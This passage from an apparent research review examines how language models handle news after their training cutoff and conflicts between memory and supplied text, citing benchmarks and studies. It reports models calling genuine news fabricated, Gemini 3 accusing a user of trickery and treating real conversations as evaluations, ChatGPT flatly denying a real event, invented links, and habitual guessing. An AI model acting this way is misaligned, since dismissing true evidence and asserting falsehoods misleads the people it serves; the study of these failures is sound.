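Documents that report a change are harder for a model to read because they contain two names of the right kind. A report that a company has a new chief executive will normally name the old one, and a report of a transfer names the player's former club. Kortukov and colleagues report that follow-up interventions confirmed a pull toward the model's own answer. If so, this pull matters more for updates than for most other texts. Their datasets contained mostly old facts that the models had got wrong, rather than facts that had changed, so the average rates may understate the problem for news.

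### Real news that looks invented

A model has no memory of anything after its training cutoff, so it has little to check a later report against. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave four recent models single passages of market news from weeks the models had no knowledge of, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. The share of genuine articles flagged was 19.9% for GLM-5.3 Flash, 41.7% for GPT-5.6, 53.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 68.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.

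The question itself prompts suspicion. Without it, the models tended to accept invented news. When they were asked to forecast a share price and the prompt included an invented article, they based the forecast on the invented event in 95% of cases, and their explanations doubted the event in only 6%. But when they were told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. Whether a model doubts a piece of news seems to depend heavily on whether the prompt suggests it might be fake.

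A date that conflicts with the year a model treats as current could be one such trigger. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested for this year both by asking models what year it was and by giving them openings such as "In 2027 there" to see whether they continued with a past tense ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). In 13 open models without post-training, the year at which the tenses switched was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training data.

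Stating a different year in the prompt changed the year that post-trained models gave in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. So a model can repeat the date it has read and still write as if that date were in the future. Models can also be wrong about when their knowledge ends. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, although it answered questions about events into late 2024. A model relying on that date would wrongly treat a year of events as beyond its knowledge.

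### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case of a model rejecting the present comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. In his account, which *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces, the model denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he gave it news articles, pictures and Wikipedia entries, it replied that they were AI-generated and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways" in them. He then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini looked up the date and conceded that it was 2025.

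Gemini rejected evidence that was already in its prompt, so the error was not only due to missing information. Its later concession suggests that the source mattered. Articles pasted by a user could have been forged, while results from the model's own search were harder to dismiss. That would fit the finding of Shapira and colleagues that a lookup tool sways models more than a user does. But Karpathy changed the setting midway through a long argument, and he thought he might have been using an early version with out-of-date instructions from Google. Either could have affected the outcome.

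Other users saw the same doubt in normal use, mostly in the summaries of its reasoning that Gemini displays. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it to edit an issue. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, she says it treated her reporting as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Its instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but it treated that as part of the fiction too. The edits it returned showed no sign of this. Another user found that Gemini doubted even web search results, so turning on search doesn't always fix the problem.

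The behaviour persisted into 2026. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that when asked in February who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro found the right name, but its reasoning first dismissed the news results as satire or an alternate reality. When asked for the most surprising events of the year so far, it considered whether the user wanted predictions. The same source reports that the model "does nearly always get to a reasonable answer". A test that scored only final answers would have found little wrong with these replies, although the model used a lot of computation on the confusion.

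Sometimes a model's mistake about the date makes its answer worse. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Gemini offered to add references to his website while he was working in Google's coding tool. The links it supplied did not exist, and its explanation was that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave him several current links. Users had noticed a similar difference between products with the previous version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one reports that the web app gave the correct date while Google's AI Studio, a site for developers, was a year behind. Another user suggested that the app had tools for looking up the date.

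These reports establish that a widely used model sometimes treated true, current information as fake, for several people and in different products. They don't show how often this happened, because people post strange conversations and not the thousands in which Gemini accepted the date. The cause is also uncertain. Blair suspects that Google trained the model on so many tests that it began to treat ordinary conversations as tests. The gap between stated dates and verb tenses is another possible explanation, but van Adrichem and colleagues studied open models, not Gemini.

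### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, Brian Barrett of *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also said his premise was false. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

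*Wired* called such errors expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain the first answer. The Tow Center concluded that the product had been inconsistent about when to search.

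Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, gives a different account in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. He got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett tried it, and inferred that OpenAI's staff had patched the problem by hand. He offers no direct evidence for that, but it is compatible with the Tow Center's explanation, since a patch could have made ChatGPT search for this topic. Perplexity's spokesman gave *Wired* another reason, that its system had marked the question as likely fraud and therefore spent less computation on the answer.

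All of these accounts place the main fault before any conflict with a document could arise. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, ChatGPT never fetched the news reports, whereas Gemini read Karpathy's articles and rejected them. ChatGPT did reject the premise of Barrett's question, that the capture had happened. Doubting a startling, unsupported claim from a stranger is reasonable, but ChatGPT was wrong to declare the claim false when its training data could not settle the matter and it had a search tool available.

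*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), posted on a personal blog in April 2026, describes a long conversation in which ChatGPT still denied that Maduro had been captured, although the story was by then months old and easy to find. One user's transcript is weak evidence, and it does not show whether ChatGPT searched and rejected the results or never searched.

### Searching, and reading what the search finds

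Controlled studies give a better idea of how often models fail to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on general questions with widely known answers and on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed fell after every model's cutoff. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast generally judged well when to search, but still failed to search for 8–10% of the news questions. They almost never searched for the general ones. They answered 83% of the news questions correctly.

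The researchers also tested the models without a search tool, where the right response to the news questions was to abstain. The five models abstained on 43–77% of these questions and answered the rest, though they had no information about the events. ChatGPT's denial of the raid was the same kind of error, but more forceful than a wrong guess.

Developers try to prevent outdated answers with instructions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a set that orders a chatbot to browse whenever it is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current. If a user asks for a picture of the current president, for example, it must first check who that is. But the model must still detect when its knowledge might be out of date. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how quickly their answers go out of date, and notes that for some questions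 the speed depends on circumstances. Maduro had held the presidency of Venezuela since 2013, for example, so for more than a decade a model could safely have answered from memory.

Knowing that a fact can change is more useful before a search than it was in the tests by Wallat and colleagues. It doesn't show whether a paragraph already in the prompt is true. But it is most of what a model needs to decide whether to search, because an unnecessary search takes only a few seconds and some computation.

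However, searching doesn't guarantee a current answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes models that ran a search, had the new information available and still gave the outdated answer, sometimes citing a page that contradicted it. The researchers studied one commercial model with its own search tool, then gave that model and six open-weight configurations identical, frozen search results. The models often answered from the snippets on the results page without opening any links, and most of the outdated answers came from those cases. Failing to open the links is therefore a likely cause, but not a certain one, because models that skip the pages so often would make many of their errors that way even if opening the links made no difference.

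## Factual accuracy and use of context compared across models

In the test of true updates, GPT-OSS-120B recalled more stable facts than any other model but gave the new answer less often than the much smaller Qwen-3-8B. A model can therefore have high factual accuracy and still make poor use of supplied text. This result doesn't show that more accurate models generally use text less well, which would take scores from many models. It also doesn't show that raising a model's accuracy makes it use text less well, which would take an experiment that changes one model's accuracy and measures its use of text before and after.

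### Recall and grounding in 15 models

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) measured factual accuracy and use of context in 15 commercial models. Their recall test has 2,104 questions, which the models answer without documents or a search tool. The team, mostly from Google, collected questions of wide interest to users, checked that Wikipedia contains the answers, and kept only the questions that five open models all got wrong. One question is who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

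In the grounding test, a model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to rely only on that document, and a request for something such as a summary or an explanation. A response passes if it properly addresses the request and the prompt supports every factual claim it makes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the responses, and the score is the average of their pass rates.

The table gives the results in percentages. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model abstained on the recall questions it did not answer correctly.

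| Model | Recall | Grounding | Abstained when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 74.2 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 19 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 36.2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 45.6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 50.0 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2 | 54.8 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 69.9 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 62.1 | 20 |
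| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 61.8 | 44 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 29.3 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4 | 56.1 | 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 58.3 | 80 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 43.1 | 17 |

o3 had good recall but poor grounding, ranking fourth on recall and second to last on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro's recall was 13 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its grounding was 5 points worse. Google DeepMind (2025) described the recall gain as a 35% cut in the error rate. By the same measure, grounding errors rose by 20%. Recall also improved on another closed-book test, SimpleQA Verified, where the score rose from 54.5% to 72.1%.

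Over all 15 models, however, recall and grounding tend slightly to rise together. If d is the difference between a model's rank on recall and its rank on grounding, the squares of d add up to 402, and the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 402) ÷ (15 × 224) = 0.28.

A trade-off would make this correlation negative. With only 15 models, two unrelated abilities would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 30% of the time, so the result is compatible with no relationship. Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in how companies train them. The correlation is −0.5 among the three Gemini models, −0.2 among the four Claude models and almost exactly zero among the six OpenAI models. The two negative values suggest a trade-off, but the groups are much too small to establish one.

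The grounding test is also a poor measure of resistance to new information. Its documents are unaltered web pages on subjects such as finance, medicine and law, so they should rarely contradict what a model has memorised. If one document in a hundred did, a model that answered from memory in every such case would lose only about one point. Most failures probably come from misreading, invention or incomplete answers. Memory can still cause failures, because a true fact that the model adds from memory counts as unsupported, but this is different from rejecting what the document says.

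Long responses are also at a disadvantage, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, a response with 20 claims passes only about two-thirds of the time. A model that writes more may therefore score lower even if each of its claims is just as likely to be supported.

Grading errors make the scores even less certain. Cheng and colleagues checked the graders against human ratings of 320 responses. Their published figures imply that 252 were grounded and 68 were not. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 42 of the 252 grounded ones. GPT-5 correctly failed 46 and wrongly failed 69. If the graders made errors at those rates for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%. Chance variation between prompts would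 not explain the five-point gap between the two Gemini models, but the effect of each model's style on the graders could explain part of it.

Using text also involves more than one ability. In the leaderboard's third test, models look up answers with a search tool. The rank correlation between this test and the grounding test is only 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on grounding and thirteenth on search. The search test is somewhat unfair to the older Gemini models, because the team removed questions that Gemini models could already answer. Even so, a model that summarises a supplied document faithfully may be mediocre at finding and combining facts from several pages.

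Later results don't always separate recall from grounding. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* page, for instance, lists a combined FACTS score of 40.6% without separate figures for either. A combined score could stay the same while a model gained ten points on one and lost ten on the other.

### Knowing when not to answer

A recall score also depends on how readily a model guesses. GPT-5 mini scored lower than the older o4-mini on the FACTS recall test, but it abstained on 67.6% of the questions and got about half of the rest right. o4-mini abstained on 10.5% and got 23% of the rest right. GPT-5 mini may well have memorised more of the answers and lost points by abstaining when it was uncertain. In August 2026, the research group Epoch AI added an instruction discouraging abstention to its *SimpleQA Verified* prompts and retired the scores it had measured without it.

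Such an instruction helps a test measure recall, but it removes any evidence about whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *AA-Omniscience* to measure both. They wanted to avoid a problem that Kalai and colleagues had described earlier that year: most tests reward guessing over abstention, and post-training then reinforces the overconfidence.

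The incentive follows from the scoring. Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns

p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

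Jackson and colleagues, who work at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, chose a penalty of one. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Besides accuracy, they report two measures:

- net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions
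- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

In the first results, from November 2025, only 3 of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining from every question. Results are much better on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), although the firm made the test harder by removing questions that most models could already answer. As of December 2026, the leader is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It didn't answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (51% to 63%, given the rounding).

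| Model | Year of result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 79% | 57% | 12% |

(The last column is calculated from the other published figures, as are the hallucination rates of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5.2.)

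Wrong answers fell from 31% of all questions for the leading model of 2025 to 12% for the leading model of 2026, but the hallucination rate did not fall. The newer model makes fewer errors because it knows more, but it still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know an answer. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a hallucination rate of 8%, so however little it knows, it answers at most 8% of all questions wrongly, fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. Two versions of Gemini 4 have rates of 4%, so low rates aren't limited to small models.

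A model with good judgement can still have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answers to 60 questions, and its confidence is accurate. If each right answer gains a point and each wrong one loses a point, answering them all gives 48 right, 12 wrong and a score of 36. Abstaining on them all gives a score of zero. Under this scoring the model should answer, although the 12 errors raise its hallucination rate. That policy might suit a lawyer who checks every citation, but probably not a patient looking up a drug dose.

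A model's rank can depend on how a test treats abstention. Claude Opus 4.1 came eighth of 15 on the FACTS recall test, which gives no credit for abstaining, and first of 36 on the original AA-Omniscience net score. Neither test gives the model a document to read. A model that abstains without a document might still answer from memory when given one that doesn't contain the answer.

### The same question with and without the evidence

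*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark that pairs each question with two nearly identical versions of a text, only one of which contains the evidence for the answer. For example, one passage says that compulsory education in the United States began in Massachusetts in 1852, and the altered version of that sentence leaves out the state and the year. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the text, or to say "I don't know" if the text is insufficient.

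A model asked when Massachusetts first required schooling should answer 1852 if the text contains the evidence and abstain if it doesn't. If the model still answers 1852 without the evidence, it has probably used its memory. Zhang and colleagues call this leakage and measure it as the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the evidence. Because the text doesn't contradict the remembered answer, leakage shows that the model relies on memory against instructions, but not that it would resist a contradiction.

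One study tested 39 open models of up to 70 billion parameters on 3,344 pairs, counting a model twice if it could run both with and without written reasoning. In the study's table, 34 of the 39 answered without evidence more often than they abstained despite having it, although the number is 35 in the text. Average leakage ranged from 6% to 15% across model families and usually rose with model size.

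As in the earlier comparisons of large and small models, the increase with size may mean only that larger models have memorised more answers to leak.

Between 15% and 41% of the unsupported answers were correct recall, depending on the model family. The rest were wrong, and could have come from faulty memories or from guesses based on the remaining text. Written reasoning made the models worse at abstaining without always increasing leakage. In the Qwen3.5 models, it raised the rate of unsupported answers from 35% to 47%, but the increase came from wrong answers, since leakage fell slightly, from 8.8% to 6.9%.

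One of the paper's side experiments suggests that correct answers are rarely lucky guesses for some kinds of question. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1-8B only on examples that had answers, after which it answered almost everything. They then tested it on 791 questions with two sets of texts, one true and one counterfactual, after removing the evidence from both. The model gave the true answer 30% of the time with the true texts, but the invented answer only 1.8% of the time with the counterfactual ones. It could not have memorised the invented answers, so 1.8% is a rough estimate of how often it could guess an answer or infer it from leftover clues, and most of the 30% presumably came from memory.

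Leakage is weaker evidence for questions that combine facts from several passages. Some of these ask the model to compare two named things, so it can guess between them without knowing anything about either. The same version of Llama gave the expected answer to 53% of the multi-passage questions without the passages.

PFaithBench also includes a direct test of contradiction, because the researchers left the evidence in both sets of texts for another comparison. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B, one of the stronger models in the study:

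| Text supplied with the question | Gave the text's answer | Gave another answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 85.5% | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| Counterfactual | 42.1% | 44.6% | 13.3% |

The questions are the same for the true and counterfactual texts, and the prompt told the model to use only the text. Gemma could read such passages, but it gave the text's answer half as often when the text was false. Every other model also did worse with the counterfactual texts, and the best of them gave the expected answer only 54% of the time. These results are stronger evidence than the FACTS grounding scores that a model can read well and still resist new information, because they compare texts that contradict memorised facts with texts that don't.

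The published figures don't separate memorised answers from other wrong answers, so some of the drop may have other causes. The grader was another model, Qwen3-30B. It might have marked some counterfactual answers wrong because they contradicted its memory, as graders did in the experiment with Mowgli's enemy. Its prompt reduced that risk by telling it to treat the reference answer as authoritative even if it was counterfactual.

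To do well overall, a model must use the evidence when it is provided and abstain when it isn't. Olmo-3-7B leaked little and rarely answered without evidence, but it also abstained on 48% of the questions when the evidence was provided. A low leakage rate, like a low hallucination rate, can therefore reflect excessive caution. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B with written reasoning, responded correctly to both versions of a question, with and without evidence, in only 64% of cases.

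### Recall and context use across languages

Models differ in size, training and style, and any of these could create or hide a link between recall and use of context. One way to avoid this problem is to compare each model with itself in different languages. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested 14 open models this way in 13 languages. They asked roughly 800 recall questions in each language, such as which country Mumbai is in. They then gave the models false statements about famous people. In one prompt, they stated that George Washington lives in India, asked which country he lives in, and told the model to answer from the given fact.

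In English, French, Swahili and Turkish, the models recalled facts better than in most of the other languages but followed the false statements less often. Llama-3-70B, for example, apologised, called the statement about Washington incorrect and replied that he had lived in the United States. All four languages use the Latin alphabet. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the shared script helps models transfer knowledge from English to Swahili and Turkish, for which there is much less training text. They describe the overall result as a trade-off between recalling facts and following a counterfactual context.

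The negative correlation is real, and differences between models can't explain it, but it could come from pooling facts that a model knows in a given language with facts that it doesn't. Several models correctly placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but failed when asked in English. A model can therefore have a memorised answer that helps it resist a false statement in one language, but no such answer in another. The people in the false statements were famous, which makes this explanation less likely, but the comparison didn't exclude people whose country the model failed to recall in the language of the question.

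Poor reading comprehension may also explain some of the errors. In another test, a prompt stated that Li Wei lived in Russia and Sergey in China, then asked who lived in Russia. The models did badly on such questions in Swahili and Turkish, even though the names belonged to nobody in particular, so no memorised fact could conflict with the prompt. (Mistral-7B refused to answer the example in English because Li Wei is a Chinese name, so stereotypes also interfered.) If models have trouble using any supplied text in Swahili, resistance to new information doesn't explain all their errors with the false statements in that language.

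Other differences between languages could matter. For example, developers may do more post-training in English and French, and so teach models to correct false claims mainly in those languages. That would both improve answers and increase resistance, without one causing the other.

### Raising the accuracy of one model

An experiment that changes a model's factuality and then measures its use of context comes closer to testing whether one affects the other. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with two versions of Llama 2 in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*. They applied methods meant to help a model reproduce facts from its training more accurately, which intervene while the model is answering and leave its weights unchanged. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers of the model, and ICD compares the model's predictions with those of a version made more prone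 to hallucinate. ITI and TruthX edit the model's internal activity to push it towards truthful answers.

The researchers measured factuality with TruthfulQA, in which the model picks the correct answer from several options, and FActScore, which checks the individual facts in longer texts. They measured use of context by supplying false facts, called edits, and asking questions that depended on them. One question asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of WWE Velocity's creator is a citizen. The edits stated that Stan Lee was the creator and that German was the official language of the United States. To answer "German", the model had to combine both edits with its memorised knowledge that Lee's wife, Joan, was an American citizen.

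The table shows the results for the version with 7 billion parameters. For the edited facts, the prompt included ten worked examples with written reasoning.

| Method | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Accuracy on edited facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| ITI | 37.0 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 66.3 | 60.5 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 65.3 | 26.5 |

(The TruthfulQA column shows MC1, the first of three scores that the paper reports for that test. The paper describes some of the falls in percentage points and others as percentages of the original score, so the raw scores are easier to compare.)

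TruthX raised the TruthfulQA score the most and lowered accuracy on edited facts by far the most. Because the researchers changed only the method, they can attribute both effects to TruthX. They conclude that improving factuality can make a model overconfident in its memory, so that it neglects the context.

The other methods cast doubt on that explanation. ITI cut accuracy on edited facts by 17 points, but it also lowered FActScore and left all three TruthfulQA scores almost unchanged, so greater factual accuracy can't have caused the loss. The intervention itself must have, perhaps by strengthening memorised answers whether or not that made the output more accurate. The evidence from DoLa is less clear, because it cut accuracy on edited facts by 20 points and lowered FActScore and MC1 but raised the other two TruthfulQA scores. Contrastive decoding had similarly mixed effects on factuality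 in the 13-billion-parameter version, where accuracy on edited facts fell from 86.3 to 64.9.

The interventions may also have damaged the model's ability to reason through several steps or to copy the format of the examples. Formatting matters because Bi and colleagues counted badly formatted answers as unfaithful. Testing the model with true statements in place of the edits would have shown how much of the loss came from general damage, as the two sets of texts did for Gemma. The researchers did run a version that breaks each question into single steps and checks each one against the edits. The unmodified model scored 54.5 and TruthX 22.6, so difficulty with long chains of reasoning doesn't explain the whole loss. They also found that every method made the context answer less probable and the memorised one more probable, which general damage wouldn't be expected to do. The interventions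 therefore did increase the influence of memory, but it's unknown how much of TruthX's 56-point loss this explains.

A more basic limitation is that the edits were counterfactual. A model scores well on TruthfulQA by rejecting false answers and on the test with edits by accepting them, so some opposition between the two scores is built into the experiment. Tests with false edits also can't show whether TruthX would make a model reject a correct report of a new chief executive, which is the more practical question.

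TruthX gained only 1.5 points even on FActScore, so its large improvement on multiple-choice questions hardly carried over to longer texts. Gemini 3 Pro improves on Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall by a much larger margin, and it is a new model, whereas TruthX edits an existing model's activity as it answers. The Llama 2 results are a reason to test both recall and use of context whenever a developer improves either, but they don't establish that knowing more facts makes a model worse at using context.

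## How training shapes reliance on memory

Unlike the methods that Bi and colleagues tested, training changes a model's weights. Researchers can therefore find out what makes a model rely on memory by varying only its training.

### A rise and fall during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that the model gets better at following supplied text at first but then gets worse, even though many of the examples include a text to work from.

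They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public datasets and tested them repeatedly during tuning. The tests used altered biographies of 500 real people, passages about invented world events, and instructions to finish famous sayings wrongly. In one test, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder".

Tuning Llama 2-7B on the Tulu collection raised its average context-following rate from 30% to 60%, but with further training the rate fell to about 35%. On the invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, the model's average score on ordinary tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept rising. A developer who watched only those scores would have trained well past the peak in context-following. On the sayings, that peak came before the model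 had been through the data once. Telling the model to prioritise the context didn't prevent the fall.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out two explanations. The first was that the model had learned new facts that contradicted the tests. About 5% of the examples in Alpaca, another of the collections, name countries or capitals, but the model still became less willing to accept false capitals when the researchers tuned it without those examples. The second was that too few examples came with a text. Only about 30% of Alpaca's do, but tuning on those alone produced the same rise and fall.

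The researchers attribute the fall in context-following to the many training examples whose supplied text is redundant. For example, a model given a passage saying that Einstein loved playing the violin can answer from memory which instrument he played, but it has to read the passage to answer a question about an unknown person called Emmy. To find the redundant cases, the researchers measured how well the model could predict each response without the text, and dropped the quarter of examples it predicted best. When they trained on the rest, context-following barely fell. The smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain this, because context-following still fell with the version of Alpaca limited to examples with a text, which was also much smaller than the full set.

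A simplified calculation shows why redundant examples do harm late in training. Each example changes the weights by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose p starts at 0.1 for examples that need the text and 0.8 for redundant ones. The changes are then proportional to 0.9 and 0.2, so training mostly teaches the model to use the text. Later, p might be 0.99 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. The changes are now proportional to 0.01 and 0.1, so the redundant examples dominate, and the model can improve on them by relying more on memory.

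Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for the first two training steps of a single-layer network, under simplifying assumptions. In Llama 2-7B, attention to the context also rose and then fell, although they don't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, report a related problem that doesn't depend on contradictions. Instruction-tuned models became worse at extracting information from a supplied text when the prompt used chat formatting. Wang and colleagues found that few examples in three tuning collections depend on the user's text, and suggest that models therefore learn to give it less weight. This resembles Goyal and colleagues' explanation, since a model learns little about using a supplied text when that text is redundant. Fouilhé and colleagues left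 out the chat formatting when they compared post-trained models with base models, so they could have missed this effect.

### Repetition, errors and rare facts in the training text

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university and main subject. Every 100 steps, they tested whether the model could recall these details, whether it could use a paragraph about someone absent from the training data, and whether its answers followed the paragraph or the training data when the two conflicted. They added one property to the training text at a time.

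| How the training text described people | Use of a paragraph about an unfamiliar person | Preferred source in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Once per document | Not learned | Memory |
| Twice per document, always consistently | Learned | Context |
| Twice, with a 1% chance of error in each detail the first time | 31.5% accuracy at the end | Memory |
| The same, but with some people much more common than others | 84.0% accuracy at the end | Memory for common people, context for rare ones |

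When training text repeats a fact, a model can learn to copy it from earlier in the text. The model has to predict the first mention of a person's birth city from memory, but it can copy the second. The models learned to copy before they learned to recall. When the training text was always consistent, copying always worked, and the models followed a false paragraph even about people whose details they had memorised well.

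A very small error rate in the first description can switch a model from copying details to recalling them from memory, provided that its memory is good enough. If 1% of the details are wrong, copying them gives the right answer at most 99% of the time, so memory is the better source once recall is more reliable than that.

The third row of the table is relevant to whether better recall harms the use of text. Every person was equally common, and the model learned to recall them all with high confidence. It then got worse at using paragraphs about unfamiliar people, even though those paragraphs contradicted nothing it had memorised. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model lost this ability because training no longer required it. With error rates of 5% and 10%, accuracy ended even lower, at 16.8% and 14.1%.

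Heavy memorisation can make a model worse at using context, but most of this damage disappeared when some people appeared much more often than others in the training text. A person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank, so the tenth most common person appeared a tenth as often as the most common one. Under this rule, the most common 5% of people receive about 74% of the mentions and the least common 5% receive less than half a percent. The model can't memorise the rare people well, so it still has to use the context. Real training text is similarly uneven, which may be why large models can recall a great many facts and still use documents. When the training text was uneven but contained no errors, however, the model preferred the context even when it was confident in its memory.

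Kim and colleagues warn that developers who remove duplicates and balance their data too aggressively could make models worse at weighing the two sources. Their evidence on duplicates is indirect, because the repetition in this experiment was a paraphrase within the same document. Developers mostly remove copied documents and passages, which would usually leave such paraphrases in place.

Versions of Pythia saved during its training tended to answer from the context early on and from memory later, and the shift was strongest in the largest models. Pythia-6.9B remained good at using text about unfamiliar subjects throughout training. These results match those from the small models, although many other things change while a real model trains.

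At first sight, their results for instruction tuning contradict the fall that Goyal and colleagues found:

| | Memorised answer before tuning | Memorised answer after | Context answer before | Context answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% | 18.3% | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 71.6% |

Both teams tuned Pythia-6.9B on Tulu, but Kim and colleagues compared only the start and end of tuning, so they would have missed any peak in between. Llama 2-7B also ended slightly above its starting point, rising from 30% to 35%. Instruction tuning can therefore make a model follow its context more overall, even if the later stages undo part of the gain. Differences in the tuning data and in when tuning stopped may help to explain why post-training lowered the share of memorised answers in Qwen3 but raised it in Ministral-3 Instruct.

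A short period of further training can also reverse a model's learned preference for memory or context. Kim and colleagues trained their small models for 500 more steps on biographies of 1,000 people. Error-free text made a model that relied on memory follow its context more. When the text contained errors, a model that had almost always followed its context did so less.

### Teaching a model new facts

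A developer can fine-tune a model on new information, which means training it further, instead of putting the information in the prompt. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. They asked each question with ten different prompts, collecting the most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown only if none of these answers was right.

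The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Its performance on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts did no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and it made more mistakes on the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect as

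accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

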